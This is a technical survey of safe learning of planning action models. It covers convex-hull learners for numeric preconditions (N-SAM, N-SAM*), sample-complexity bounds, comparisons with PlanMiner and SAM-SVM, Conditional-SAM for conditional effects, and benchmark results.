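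The results for straight lines are much better under more favourable distributions, such as a finite mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points). Most examples then lie well inside their region, and only a few determine its edges. The share of cases in which the classifier abstains shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The circle and the two arcs are so damaging because none of their points lies inside the region.

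Abstaining classifiers have to be certain of every "no" as well as every "yes", but a planner needs to be certain only of every "yes", since it can treat "no" and "I don't know" alike. Kivinen proved that the reliable learners of Rivest and Sloan, which have to be certain of both, cannot learn rectangles from any finite number of examples, though a safe planner can learn them easily. To be sure that a state is outside a rectangle, a learner has to know that at least one variable exceeds its limit, which is an either-or condition like the one in the bridge example.

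The same goes for plain lists of facts. Kivinen proved that reliable learners need more than a polynomial number of examples to learn such lists, even without negations, although safe learners need only a number proportional to the length of the list. Kivinen (1992) reports in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* that the number stays high for reliable learners even when all states are equally likely.

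Rivest and Sloan avoid this obstacle by using a teacher who breaks a rule into small steps, each of which joins two earlier results with "and" or "or", and teaches one step per lesson. Joining 20 facts takes 19 lessons. Each lesson has a limited number of candidate rules, so the learner can keep all those that fit and answer "I don't know" when they disagree. Rivest and Sloan prove that this learner never gives a wrong answer and, with probability at least 1 − δ, answers on all but a fraction ε of cases. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the rule. Recorded plans can't provide these lessons because they show only that the whole precondition held.

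### Why effects are easier to learn

Each record of a drive gives the truck's exact fuel level before and after, so it fully shows the drive's effect on fuel in that state. For learning the preconditions, the same record only adds one more state in which driving worked.

Mordoch and colleagues treat the learning of numerical effects as regression, which means fitting a formula to data, with a limit on the largest error in any variable. They rely on *Valid generalisation from approximate interpolation* (Anthony, Bartlett and colleagues, 1996), which establishes when a formula that is close to the truth on every example is also close on nearly all new cases. From this work they derive a lower bound. If ε is the tolerated share of test trajectories with too large an error, the number of training trajectories must be at least proportional to

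(D + ln(1/δ)) / ε

D measures how flexible the family of possible effects is. It is the largest number of states on which the formulas can produce every pattern of "close enough" and "too far off" relative to the real effect. When D is infinite, no finite number of trajectories is enough. This happens if the fuel level after a drive could be any function of the level before, since one observed drive then gives no information about the next.

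For linear effects in k variables, D grows no faster than k². There are about k² weights to find, because each of the k new values is a weighted sum of the k old ones. With exact records, k + 1 sufficiently varied examples determine all these weights. Restricting effects to linear formulas therefore makes them learnable. Restricting preconditions to linear ones does not do the same for a safe learner, as the circle example shows.

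### "Impossible" and "exponential"

An impossibility result means that for some distributions no finite number of examples reaches the chosen ε and δ. An exponential bound is finite, but each additional variable or digit multiplies it. Kivinen proved that rectangles cannot be learned reliably. He also proved that lists of facts can be learned reliably in principle, because n facts have only 2^n states and a learner could eventually see them all, but that no polynomial number of examples is enough. The worst-case bound for conditional effects, which occur only when a further condition holds, is also exponential.

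Computers store numbers with limited precision, so learning that would otherwise be impossible becomes possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of digits stored. Goldberg notes this effect for a related family. For the machine with a dangerous range of speeds, storing speed in 10 binary digits gives 1,024 possible speeds, and any unseen one could be the dangerous range. When all speeds are equally likely, the learner needs about 3,070 examples to see 95% of them. With 20 digits it needs about 3.1 million, and with 32 digits, a common format, almost 13 billion.

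N-SAM learns linear inequalities despite the circle example. It has no worst-case guarantee of completeness, but no safe learner of linear inequalities could have one when numbers are recorded exactly.

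## Numeric conditions: the convex hull method and its results

N-SAM is meant for domains in which every numeric precondition is a linear inequality, or several joined by "and", and every numeric effect is a linear formula. It learns the true-or-false facts with SAM. For the numbers, it treats each state in which an action occurred as a point, with one axis for each numeric variable. If loading involves a truck's weight and its fuel, each recorded loading is a point on a plane.

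Mordoch and colleagues built N-SAM around the convex hull of these points. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a given set of points. On a plane, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. N-SAM's learned precondition allows the action only inside the hull. Each flat side of the hull becomes one linear inequality in the learned model, so an ordinary numeric planner can use the model.

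N-SAM uses regression to fit linear formulas for an action's effects and accepts only formulas that reproduce every record exactly. With n variables, it needs at least n + 1 sufficiently varied records of the action.

The method also covers some nonlinear conditions. If a precondition may depend on the product of two variables, N-SAM adds that product to the state as another variable, and the condition becomes linear in the expanded set of variables.

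### Why the hull is safe

Suppose that one of the real preconditions is the inequality w·s ≤ k, where s is the list of values in a state and w·s is a weighted sum of them. The action succeeded in the recorded states s₁ to sₘ, so all of them satisfy the inequality. Any state s inside the hull is a weighted average of the recorded ones, with weights λ₁ to λₘ that are not negative and add up to 1. Therefore

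w·s = λ₁(w·s₁) + … + λₘ(w·sₘ) ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₘ)k = k

The new state satisfies the inequality too. The same holds for every other inequality in the precondition, so the action is possible everywhere in the hull.

For example, if a truck has made a trip with 200 kg of cargo and 50 litres of fuel, and the same trip with 400 kg and 30 litres, it can also make the trip with 300 kg and 40 litres, because any linear condition that allows the first two cases also allows the one halfway between them.

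The argument needs only convexity, so the hull is also safe when the real region is a disc or another convex shape. The argument can fail when the region is not convex, as with a bridge that a truck may cross if it weighs at most 20 tonnes or drives at no more than 40 km/h. A 10-tonne truck at 80 km/h may cross, and so may a 40-tonne truck at 20 km/h. The hull also includes the point halfway between them, a 25-tonne truck at 50 km/h, which breaks both limits.

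Averaging also protects the predicted effects. The learned formula and the real one give the same result in every recorded state. Both are linear, so both turn an average of states into the same average of results, and they must agree throughout the hull. (This assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding weakens it.)

### Workers moving between two farms

Mordoch and colleagues use the "move-slow" action from the Farmland domain as a worked example. It sends one worker from a farm to an adjacent one, and its only numeric precondition is that the origin farm has at least one worker. Three numeric variables could be relevant: the number of workers at the origin, the number at the destination, and a running total of costs. The learner has three records of the action.

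| Record | Workers at departure | Workers at destination | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

N-SAM needs four points that do not lie in one plane, because three points form a triangle, which has no volume. With fewer points, it forbids the action in every state, so a planner cannot use anything N-SAM learns from these three successes.

An improved version, N-SAM*, works inside the plane instead. It takes the first record as the origin and subtracts it from the others, which leaves the differences (−1, 0, 0) and (9, 0, −1). A standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, turns these into two perpendicular directions that span the plane. N-SAM* then projects the points onto the plane, computes their hull there, and adds an equation that keeps the planner from leaving the plane. If w is the number of workers at the farm of departure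 and c is the cost so far, the learned conditions come to:

- the destination has exactly 0 workers
- c ≤ 1
- w + 9c ≤ 11
- w + 10c ≥ 11

Three records do not determine the effects uniquely. The destination was always empty before the move and had one worker afterwards, so "always 1" and "five times the old number plus 1" fit as well as the real formula, "old number plus 1". N-SAM* may choose any formula that fits exactly. The choice is harmless because the learned model allows the move only when the destination is empty, and then all these formulas give 1.

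The result is safe but very strict. If costs, like workers, come in whole numbers, only the three states in the table satisfy all four conditions. A fourth record, for example one with 4 workers at the departure, 3 at the destination and a cost of 0, would turn the triangle into a solid with four corners. N-SAM could then learn the action too, and the effects would be unique, but the only whole-number states in the solid would be its corners.

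Most of this strictness comes from irrelevant variables. If the hull were built only from the number of workers at the farm of departure, the one variable that affects the precondition, the model learned from the same four records would allow the move with any number from 1 to 11, whatever the cost and the number of workers at the destination. It would still forbid the move with 12 workers, because a hull never extends past the largest recorded value, even though the real condition has no upper limit. A model learned from small farms therefore does not carry over to large ones.

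### No safe learner can allow more

N-SAM* is the numeric counterpart of SAM. No learner that guarantees safety can allow an action in more states from the same records. To prove this, Mordoch and colleagues consider a state that N-SAM* rules out. It lies either outside one of the hull's flat sides or off the plane that contains the records, so some linear inequality holds for every record but not for this state. That inequality could be the real precondition, so a learner that allowed the action there could not guarantee safety from these records.

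Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* that recorded failures would not help a safe learner. The real region is convex and contains every success, so it includes the whole hull, and no failure can lie inside the hull. The hull is also a set of linear inequalities joined by "and", so it could be the real region. A safe learner has to allow for that, however many failures it has seen.

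If the learner knew that the precondition was a single inequality, it could use one failure to infer that the action is safe in a state directly across the hull from that failure. A straight boundary that ruled out both states would also rule out every point on the line between them, including points in the hull.

### How slowly a hull fills up

If the examples lie on a circle, no number of them is enough, so N-SAM has no worst-case bound on sample complexity. If they are spread evenly through a solid region, the convex hull eventually fills it, but the number of examples needed grows very fast with the number of variables.

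A short argument gives a lower limit on the number of points whose convex hull can fill a given share of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Let y be any point in the hull of m points in the ball. Since y is a weighted average of those points, at least one of them, x, reaches at least as far in the direction of y as y does. The angle at y between the ball's centre and x is then at least 90 degrees, so y lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to x. This smaller ball has at most half the radius, and hence at most 1/2^d of the volume. Together, the m smaller balls cover the hull, so the hull fills at most m/2^d of the large ball.

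With 80 points, that is at most 8% in 10 dimensions and less than 0.01% in 20. If new states are drawn from the same uniform distribution, these percentages are also upper limits on the share of new states in which the learned model allows the action.

The actual requirement is much higher. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a result by Peter Pivovarov that a hull needs roughly d^(d/2) random points to fill most of a ball. The table compares both figures with the earlier bound for a learner that is allowed to assume the precondition is a box.

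| Variables | Hull: fewest points that could fill 95% of a ball | Hull: rough number needed, d^(d/2) | Box: examples for ε = δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 973 | 100,000 | 2,397 |
| 20 | 996,148 | 10 trillion | 5,348 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 10²² | 8,509 |

The figures in the third column indicate only the scale, because Pivovarov's result describes growth in high dimensions and leaves out constant factors.

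A cube or a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) needs fewer points than a ball. Frieze and colleagues report that an exponential number is enough for both. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, prove that at least exponentially many are necessary for distributions on convex regions with log-concave density, which include every uniform distribution. The hull can also miss points below the surface. *Cramér transform, half-space depth and threshold phenomena for convex bodies* (2026) shows that if one shrinks a centred convex region by any fixed factor, the smaller copy still contains points that a random hull captures only after exponentially many draws.

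In high dimensions, even a uniformly filled ball starts to resemble the circle. A theorem in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) implies that if 100 points are drawn uniformly at random from a 20-dimensional ball, there is an over 99% chance that none lies in the convex hull of the others, in which case a learner trained on any 99 of them would refuse the remaining one.

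These results matter less when an action involves only two or three numeric variables. In eight of the ten domain versions that Mordoch and colleagues later tested, no action involves more than six. With six variables, the lower limit from the smaller balls is 61 points for 95% of the volume. This does not rule out success with a few dozen plans, since each plan may use the same action several times.

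### Running time

Computing the hull also becomes slow as variables are added. Mordoch and colleagues describe the running time of N-SAM* as linear in the number of recorded transitions, but this is true only for actions with up to three numeric variables. With T transitions and n variables, their own formula includes the term

T^⌊n/2⌋ / ⌊n/2⌋!

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. For 1,000 transitions this term is 1,000 at two or three variables, 500,000 at four and about 42 billion at eight. It is exponential in the number of variables.

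The researchers' convex hull program accepts at most eight dimensions. Two of their domain versions exceed that limit because they include products of variables. In Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, one action involves 9 numeric variables, and adding all squares and pairwise products brings the total to 54 terms. The researchers therefore gave the learner the terms that each action uses, which left at most 5. They did not provide the coefficients or signs, but a user without a model of the domain might not know the relevant terms either.

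### The 2023 experiments

Mordoch and colleagues began with 12 benchmark domains and kept the nine versions that N-SAM could handle, leaving out those with conditional effects or preconditions that are equations. For each version, they generated random problems, solved them with a planner that had the real model, and split them into training and test problems in five ways. N-SAM learned from up to 51 trajectories. A planner then had 60 seconds to solve each test problem with the learned model, and a separate program checked every plan against the real model.

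| Domain | Share of test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Driverlog, with products | 1.00 |
| Farmland | 0.98 |
| Driverlog, linear | 0.97 |
| Zenotravel | 0.94 |
| Depot | 0.93 |
| Sailing | 0.81 |
| Counters | 0.80 |
| Satellite | 0.66 |
| Rovers | 0.38 |

In Farmland, the learner solved nearly every problem after seeing only one of the two actions. It is hard to judge how reliable the individual shares are. The researchers list a variance for each, but those for Counters (0.92) and Rovers (0.69) are too large to be variances of numbers between 0 and 1.

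A problem can go unsolved because the learned model is too strict or because the planner ran out of time. The researchers counted these outcomes separately. As the number of trajectories rose, the planner declared fewer problems unsolvable but ran out of time more often, because a less strict model gives it more possibilities to search. A share of solved problems below 1 therefore partly reflects the planner's speed.

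In the Rovers domain, vehicles collect and transmit data on another planet. It has 26 kinds of true-or-false fact, far more than most of the other domains, but only two kinds of numeric variable, so much of its difficulty probably comes from the facts. In their later experiments, Mordoch and colleagues found that the learned action for sending rock data required the rover to carry equipment for soil analysis. The real action has no such condition, so under the learned model a rover without that equipment could not send its rock data even when it was actually able to.

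A few such conditions are enough to block many plans. In the 2023 test, the learned numeric preconditions for Rovers allowed 94% of the steps in the correct plans. If each step independently had a 94% chance of being allowed, all the steps of a 16-step plan would be allowed only 37% of the time.

### Recall beyond the test plans

The 94% describes only states in successful plans. Mordoch and colleagues also examined other states for the July 2025 revision of their follow-up paper. They split 100 problems per domain into 80 for training and 20 for testing, again in five different ways. From each test problem they ran 200 random actions, a quarter of them impossible, and added the results to the correct plans. Among the tested states where an action can really be taken, they then measured the share in which the learned model allows it. This share is called semantic recall.

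N-SAM* and N-SAM had the same recall at the largest training sets. The next table lists these values next to the shares of problems that N-SAM solved in 2023.

| Domain | Most numeric variables in one action | Semantic recall, 2025 | Share solved, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel | 5 (out of 54 terms) | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Counters | 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Driverlog, linear | 6 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Rovers | 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
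| Depot | 4 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Farmland | 3 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Sailing | 3 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Satellite | 6 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Minecraft | 6 | 0.03 | not tested |

In Depot, where trucks and hoists move crates, the learned model rules out nearly two thirds of the cases in which an action would work, yet a similar model solved 93% of the problems. The two lowest values belong to domains with six variables per action, as the geometry would suggest, but the number of variables does not fully explain the results. Linear Driverlog also has six but reaches 0.52, well above the 0.31 for Sailing, which has three.

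Recall rose slowly with more data. In Depot, it rose from 0.23 after 10 trajectories to 0.27 after 20 and 0.36 after 70. In Satellite, where satellites point instruments and take pictures, it rose from 0.07 after 20 trajectories to 0.13 after 80.

The last two columns come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. The 2025 planners had 30 minutes per problem instead of one minute. The 2023 learner also had less to learn, because its equations for an action's effects included only the variables that occur in those effects, not every variable the action could involve.

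This kind of knowledge can make a large difference. In the first version of the follow-up paper, from December 2023, Mordoch and colleagues ran both learners with and without a list of the variables in each action's preconditions. In Depot, the list raised the share of problems solved by more than 40%. Without it, N-SAM solved no Satellite problems and N-SAM* solved about 10%, far below the 66% in the table. But in Counters, both learners did worse with the list when they had between 10 and 40 trajectories, because the planner had so much to search with the looser models that it ran out of time or memory.

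In one comparison from the 2025 experiments, modest recall did accompany high coverage. With a few Zenotravel trajectories, N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems, although its recall rose only from 0.26 to 0.56 over the first four. N-SAM had zero recall over the same four trajectories and solved no problems with so little data. The projection onto a plane helps most clearly in Zenotravel. In Rovers, given 10 to 30 trajectories, N-SAM* solved 3% to 16% more problems than N-SAM. The two performed about equally in most other domains, because ordinary plans soon provide enough varied records of each common action.

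Every plan from both learners worked, as the theory predicts. The error in the predicted effects was zero in every domain.

### A learner without the guarantee

PlanMiner, the learner that missed the need for a worker in Farmland, generalises much further. *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern, 2026) describes how it works. It first searches for a formula that describes how each number changes, using symbolic regression, which tries out and combines many candidate formulas. Then it compares the numbers in pairs and notes which comparisons ("less than", "greater than" or "equal") held in all the records. Finally, a rule-based classifier picks the combination of facts and comparisons that makes up the action.

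A few simple comparisons rule out far fewer states than a hull with many sides. In Depot, PlanMiner's recall was 1.00 after two trajectories. The table compares recall after 80 trajectories, or after the last number of trajectories at which the results still changed. It also shows the average share of test problems for which PlanMiner's model led to an impossible plan.

| Domain | Recall, N-SAM* | Recall, PlanMiner | Impossible plans, PlanMiner | Solved more problems |
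|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 0.31 | 1.00 | 100% | N-SAM* |
| Farmland | 0.35 | 0.90 | 75% | N-SAM* |
| Rovers | 0.44 | 0.86 | 36% | PlanMiner |
| Counters | 0.64 | 1.00 | 31% | N-SAM* |
| Depot | 0.36 | 1.00 | 4% | PlanMiner |
| Zenotravel | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1% | N-SAM* |
| Driverlog, linear | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0% | PlanMiner |

In Sailing, 90% of the cases that PlanMiner's model allowed were actually possible, yet every plan failed. A plan fails if a single step is impossible. The planner also does not choose its steps at random, and it is likely to take a wrongly allowed action that offers a shortcut to the goal.

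A model can also be unsafe because it gets the effects of actions wrong, as probably happened in Rovers. All the tested cases that PlanMiner's model allowed there were possible, but 36% of the problems still led to impossible plans. Wrong effects are the likely cause, since the model made large errors in predicting numbers.

Wrong effects can also make a model useless without making it dangerous. Refuelling a plane in Zenotravel sets its fuel to the tank's capacity, but PlanMiner learned that refuelling adds the full capacity to the fuel already there. With this and other mistakes in the model, the planners reported 95% to 100% of the test problems as unsolvable.

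PlanMiner nevertheless solved more problems than the safe learners in Depot, both versions of Driverlog, and Rovers for most training set sizes. In Depot and Driverlog it produced hardly any impossible plans. Numeric preconditions are rare in these two domains. The linear version of Driverlog has none, and Depot has one across its five actions. The hull therefore mostly adds restrictions that the real actions lack, so the guarantee reduces the number of problems solved while preventing few failures. However, a user who did not know the real model could not have predicted that PlanMiner would do well in Depot and fail completely in Sailing.

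PlanMiner also had trouble with larger or more complex inputs. It had ten minutes to learn each model, and in Satellite it failed to finish in that time when given 50 or more trajectories. In Minecraft, a domain based on the video game, where the player gathers materials to build a pogo stick, it stopped with an error at every training set size. N-SAM* produced models for Minecraft, but they allowed only 3% of the possible cases.

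### Reaching past the hull

Because N-SAM is ineffective in some benchmarks, Watted and colleagues give up the safety guarantee to learn broader models. Their learner, SAM-SVM, generates artificial examples of failure and separates them from the real successes with flat boundaries. It fits these boundaries with a support vector machine, a standard method that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. The resulting model allows the action in part of the space outside the hull.

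Two ways of inventing failures have been proposed. One stretches the hull outwards from its centre, for example by 30%, and treats random points on the enlarged surface as failures. If the stretch is too small, the model stays nearly as strict as N-SAM's, and if it is too large, the planner may produce impossible plans. The other counts an action as having failed in every recorded state outside the hull where the agent did something else. This is often wrong, since a truck that drives away could have loaded another package instead, but states where the agent never takes the action may still roughly indicate where it is impossible.

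On standard benchmarks, SAM-SVM learned more accurate models and solved more problems than earlier methods. A hybrid of SAM-SVM and N-SAM gave the most consistent results across most domains. It did best in domains with many numeric preconditions and effects when it used the states in which the agent took a different action.

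## Conditional effects: an exponential lower bound and what happens in practice

SAM, the safe learner for lists of facts, assumes that an action has the same effects every time, but many actions don't. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (PDDL is a standard language for writing action models). A medicine cures the flu but causes an allergic reaction in patients with a particular rare blood type. The reaction is a conditional effect, which means it occurs only if a further condition, called its antecedent, holds before the action. Here the antecedent is the rare blood type.

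A conditional effect can be removed by splitting the action in two, with one version for patients with the rare blood type and one for everyone else, but an action with ten independent conditional effects would need 1,024 versions. Nebel (2011) proved in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* that no compact translation can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only linearly in length. The learner also can't control how someone else described the recorded actions, as Mordoch, Stern and colleagues (2023) point out in an earlier workshop version of the flu-medicine paper.

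### Side effects that no record shows

Suppose no recorded patient had a reaction, and the next patient is over 65 and has a fever. Some recorded patients had a fever and others were over 65, but none were over 65 with a fever. The records fit a medicine with no side effects, but they also fit one that causes a reaction in feverish patients over 65. The learned model could be wrong whichever outcome it predicted, so a safe learner has to forbid the medicine for this patient.

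To allow the medicine, the learner must rule out every combination of facts about the patient that could trigger a reaction. It can rule out a combination only if the records include a patient who had that combination, took the medicine and had no reaction. The learner must do the same for everything else the medicine might change.

With 12 facts, there are 1,760 ways to choose three and say whether each is true or false. One patient without a reaction rules out the 220 combinations that held for that patient. If each fact about a patient were like a separate coin toss, about 80 patients without a reaction would probably rule out all 1,760. Identical patients would rule out only the same 220, no matter how many there were.

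### Four rules and a set of candidates

Conditional-SAM, the learner that Mordoch and colleagues developed, keeps a set of candidate antecedents for every action and every literal. At first this set contains every combination of up to n literals, together with the empty combination, which stands for an effect that always occurs. The user has to supply the limit n. The learner then applies four rules to each recorded transition. The first is SAM's own rule for deleting preconditions. The other three deal with effects:

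- Not a result: if a literal is false after the action, no combination that held before the action can be its antecedent.
- Must be an effect: if a literal changes from false to true, the action caused the change, and the antecedent held before the action.
- Not an antecedent: if a literal changes from false to true, no combination that failed to hold before the action can be its antecedent.

The last rule works only if each literal has at most one antecedent per action. If lack of sleep could also cause the reaction, a reaction in a tired patient with ordinary blood would not show that the rare blood type is harmless. Mordoch and colleagues outline a version for such cases but leave it for future work because it would have to eliminate far more candidates.

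Several candidates may remain after the last record. Conditional-SAM then adds a precondition for each literal that the action might make true. If the records show the action producing the literal, the model allows the action only if one of the following holds:

- The literal is already true.
- None of the candidates holds.
- All of the candidates hold.

In the last case, the model predicts that the literal will become true. If the records never show the action producing the literal, only the first two options are available.

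The real antecedent, if there is one, is always among the candidates, so the effect occurs when all of them hold and doesn't occur when none of them does. When the literal is already true, the effect would change nothing.

This argument fails if the user sets n too low. Suppose the reaction requires three facts together and the user sets n to 1. Records that include every pair of these facts, but never all three, can eliminate each individual fact as a candidate. The model would then predict no reaction for a patient with all three facts and allow the medicine.

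### Four patients

One version of the example has only three facts: whether the patient has the rare blood type, a fever and an allergic reaction. The limit n is 1, anyone may take the medicine, and nobody has a reaction beforehand. The reaction starts with seven candidate antecedents: "always", the three facts and their three negations.

| Record | Candidates left for the reaction | Patients the model allows |
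|---|---|---|
| None yet | all seven | none |
| Ordinary blood, no fever: no reaction | rare blood, fever, reaction | ordinary blood and no fever |
| Rare blood, fever: reaction | rare blood, fever | also rare blood and fever |
| Ordinary blood, fever: no reaction | rare blood | also ordinary blood and fever |

After the second patient, either the blood type or the fever could be the cause. The two candidates predict the same outcome for patients with both or neither, so the model allows the medicine for them. The third patient shows that fever alone does not cause a reaction, which leaves only the blood type.

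The learner can now predict exactly when the reaction occurs, but it still will not treat patients with rare blood and no fever because it has no record of what else the medicine does to them. The medicine might give them a fever or even change their blood type. The learner considers even the second possibility, which a doctor would dismiss, because it treats every fact as something an action might change. The record of a fourth patient, with rare blood and no fever, shows which other effects occur, so in this small world the learner needs one patient of every kind.

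### How many trajectories are always enough

The derivation of the sample bound for Conditional-SAM follows the same steps as for SAM, except that the learner can return many more models, because the models also differ in their remaining candidates.

With |F| facts, each action has 3^|F| possible lists of preconditions. There are 2|F| literals that it might produce, and each has its own set of candidates. If K is the number of combinations of up to n literals, 2^K different sets could remain for each literal. With |A| actions, the union bound gives

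m ≥ (|F||A| ln 3 + 2|F||A| K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Mordoch and colleagues then replace K with a simpler upper bound, (2e|F|/n)^n, where e is about 2.718. For a fixed n, the main term grows in proportion to |A| · |F|^(n+1), with |F|^n coming from the combinations and one more |F| from the choice of result.

Two of the test domains show how large this bound becomes at ε = δ = 5%. Miconic, an elevator domain, has 3 actions, 6 kinds of fact and antecedents of up to 2 literals, so the formula gives roughly 130,000 trajectories. Nurikabe, a tile puzzle, has 4 actions, 12 kinds of fact and antecedents of up to 3 literals, so the formula gives about 14 million. Using the exact value of K lowers these figures to about 37,000 and 2.7 million. The researchers had 100 trajectories for Miconic and 52 for Nurikabe.

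These calculations are only illustrative, because they use counts from the lifted models, while the theorem covers models without parameters. They also count each kind of fact once, even if an action's parameters can fill it in several ways. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) counts up to 31 facts that a condition in Nurikabe could mention. With 31 in place of 12, the formula gives about 610 million trajectories.

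### A mix of problems that slows every safe learner

A better algorithm could not avoid this growth. Mordoch and colleagues prove it by constructing a world and a mix of problems in which every safe learner needs a similar number of trajectories:

1. There are three groups of facts. Each action has one goal fact, and the remaining facts are half flags and half forbidden facts.
2. Each action makes its own goal fact true and changes nothing else. One extra action does nothing at all.
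3. Every problem starts with all goal facts false, exactly n flags true, and all forbidden facts true except one. Chance determines which n flags are true and which forbidden fact is false.
4. With probability 1 − 4ε, the goal is empty, and doing nothing solves the problem. Otherwise the goal is to make one randomly chosen goal fact true while the other goal facts and the one false forbidden fact stay false. A single action achieves this.

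In medical terms, the flags are a patient's traits and the forbidden facts are side effects. Each patient has exactly n of the traits and already has every side effect but one.

If a problem's combination of action, flags and false forbidden fact does not appear in the records, the action might have a hidden conditional effect that makes this forbidden fact true whenever these n flags are true. No record rules this out. In records of the same action with other flags, at least one of the n flags was false, so the effect would not have occurred. In records with a different forbidden fact false, this one was already true, so the effect would not have been visible. Records of other actions are irrelevant.

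A safe learner must therefore forbid the action in this problem. No other plan works, because every other action either does nothing or makes true a fact that the goal requires to be false, and no action can make that fact false again.

A fraction 4ε of problems have a goal, and the learner may leave at most a fraction ε of all problems unsolved, so it must have seen at least three quarters of the possible combinations. Suppose there are four actions with goals, ten flags and ten forbidden facts, and ε is 5%. There are 400 combinations with n = 1 and 4,800 with n = 3. For n = 3, the learner has to see 3,600 combinations, but only one trajectory in five has a goal, so it needs about 18,000 trajectories even if no combination repeats. With random repeats, it needs about 33,000.

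For the general case, Mordoch and colleagues assume at least three times as many facts as actions. At least a third of the facts are then flags and at least a third are forbidden. Up to a constant factor, every safe learner needs at least

(|F||A| · (|F|/3n)^n + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories. For a fixed n, this grows in proportion to |A| · |F|^(n+1), just like the number that is always enough for Conditional-SAM. If n is 3, doubling the number of facts multiplies the main term of both bounds by 16. In this sense no safe learner can do better, although the constants are far apart. At n = 3, the factor raised to the power n is more than 4,000 times as large in the upper bound as in the lower one.

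The growth is exponential in n. With 20 flags, there are 190 ways for exactly two to be true and 184,756 ways for exactly ten, so Conditional-SAM needs a small limit on the size of antecedents.

The construction resembles a classic one by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. They also give most of the probability to one uninformative case, and in one application they use inputs with exactly k facts true. They prove that learning rules that join any number of conditions by "or", each with up to k literals, requires at least on the order of |F|^k/ε examples. Their result holds even for learners that see failures and may make mistakes, because the rules can be very complicated.

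In the world that Mordoch and colleagues construct, the real model is extremely simple. It has no conditional effects, and a learner that always chose the simplest model would get everything right after seeing each action once. A safe learner needs more examples only because it has to rule out side effects that don't exist.

Because the safe learner must be certain, its bound grows with the number of possibilities rather than the logarithm of that number, as with El-Yaniv and Wiener's abstaining classifier. With the lifted counts for Nurikabe, the safe learner needs 2.7 million trajectories to reproduce 95% of new trajectories with 95% confidence. A learner that may return any model that fits the data needs about 16,000, but its plans could fail.

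### Six benchmark domains

Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on six domains that meet its assumptions. In five of them, some effects apply to objects that are not among the action's parameters. In Miconic, for example, when the elevator stops at a floor, every passenger on board whose destination is that floor gets off. The action's only parameter is the floor, so the learner adds a variable for passengers and looks for effects on all of them. The preconditions it adds must also hold for every passenger.

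The researchers generated 100 problems per domain and tried to solve them with two planners, Fast Downward and Fast-Forward, using the real model. In Nurikabe, the planners solved only 52 problems within the 60-second limit per problem. The researchers then trained the learner on part of each dataset and tested its model on the rest, using five different splits and the same time limit. The table shows the results for the largest training sets, with the better planner for each domain. The last column comes from a later test by Jewett and colleagues.

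| Domain | n | Solved | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory or other resources | Semantic recall | Solved in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Maintenance | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 98% |
| Miconic | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 82% |
| Citycar | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.99 | 10% |
| Briefcase | 1 | 16% | 25% | 59% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Nurikabe | 3 | 0% | not given | not given | not given | 0% |

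In Maintenance, which is about assigning mechanics to airports, one trajectory was enough to solve every test problem. In Satellite, according to the 2023 workshop version, one trajectory was enough to solve 70% of the problems, and 31 trajectories were enough to solve all of them.

The Satellite result, however, is weak evidence about learning conditional effects because, as Jewett and colleagues point out, the conditions in this domain are redundant. Each effect makes a fact true only if it isn't true already, which has the same outcome as making it true every time. Maintenance is also an easy test, with one action and three kinds of fact. Miconic is the best evidence that Conditional-SAM can learn real conditional effects from few examples, since it has three such effects, with antecedents of up to two literals.

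### When the planner is the obstacle

In Citycar, where a planner builds and demolishes roads for cars, and Briefcase, where moving a briefcase moves everything inside it, the planners failed on test problems because they ran out of time or memory. They never declared a problem unsolvable, as they would have if the learned models had been too strict. The models in both domains allowed at least 99% of the possible actions in the recorded states, so more trajectories would hardly have helped.

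In Citycar, planners solved more problems with the model learned from one trajectory than with models learned from more data. The first model lacked the action for demolishing a road, which affects objects that aren't among its parameters. Once the action appeared in the data, the learner added it with all its extra preconditions, and the planners ran out of time more often.

Mordoch and colleagues suggest that these preconditions slow the planners down. The real preconditions are plain lists, but each condition that Conditional-SAM adds has up to three alternatives joined by "or". Nebel proved that general formulas in preconditions add expressive power that conditional effects cannot replace if plans may grow only linearly, and concluded that such formulas make planning harder. The learned model can therefore be harder to plan with than the real one, even if both allow the same actions in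 practice.

How Fast Downward processes such conditions probably adds to the problem. A developer explains on the program's issue tracker that the planner rewrites a condition as a list of alternatives and makes a separate copy of the action for each (davidspeck (2026), *Add translator option for representing disjunctive formulas using derived variables*). Ten conditions with three alternatives each can produce 59,049 copies. In July 2026 the developers added two optional settings that use auxiliary facts to avoid this growth. With them, Fast Downward solved some problems with complex conditions that had been too large for it. The old method is still the default because it often works best on standard domains. The tests did not include models from Conditional-SAM, so it is unclear how much the new settings would help with those models.
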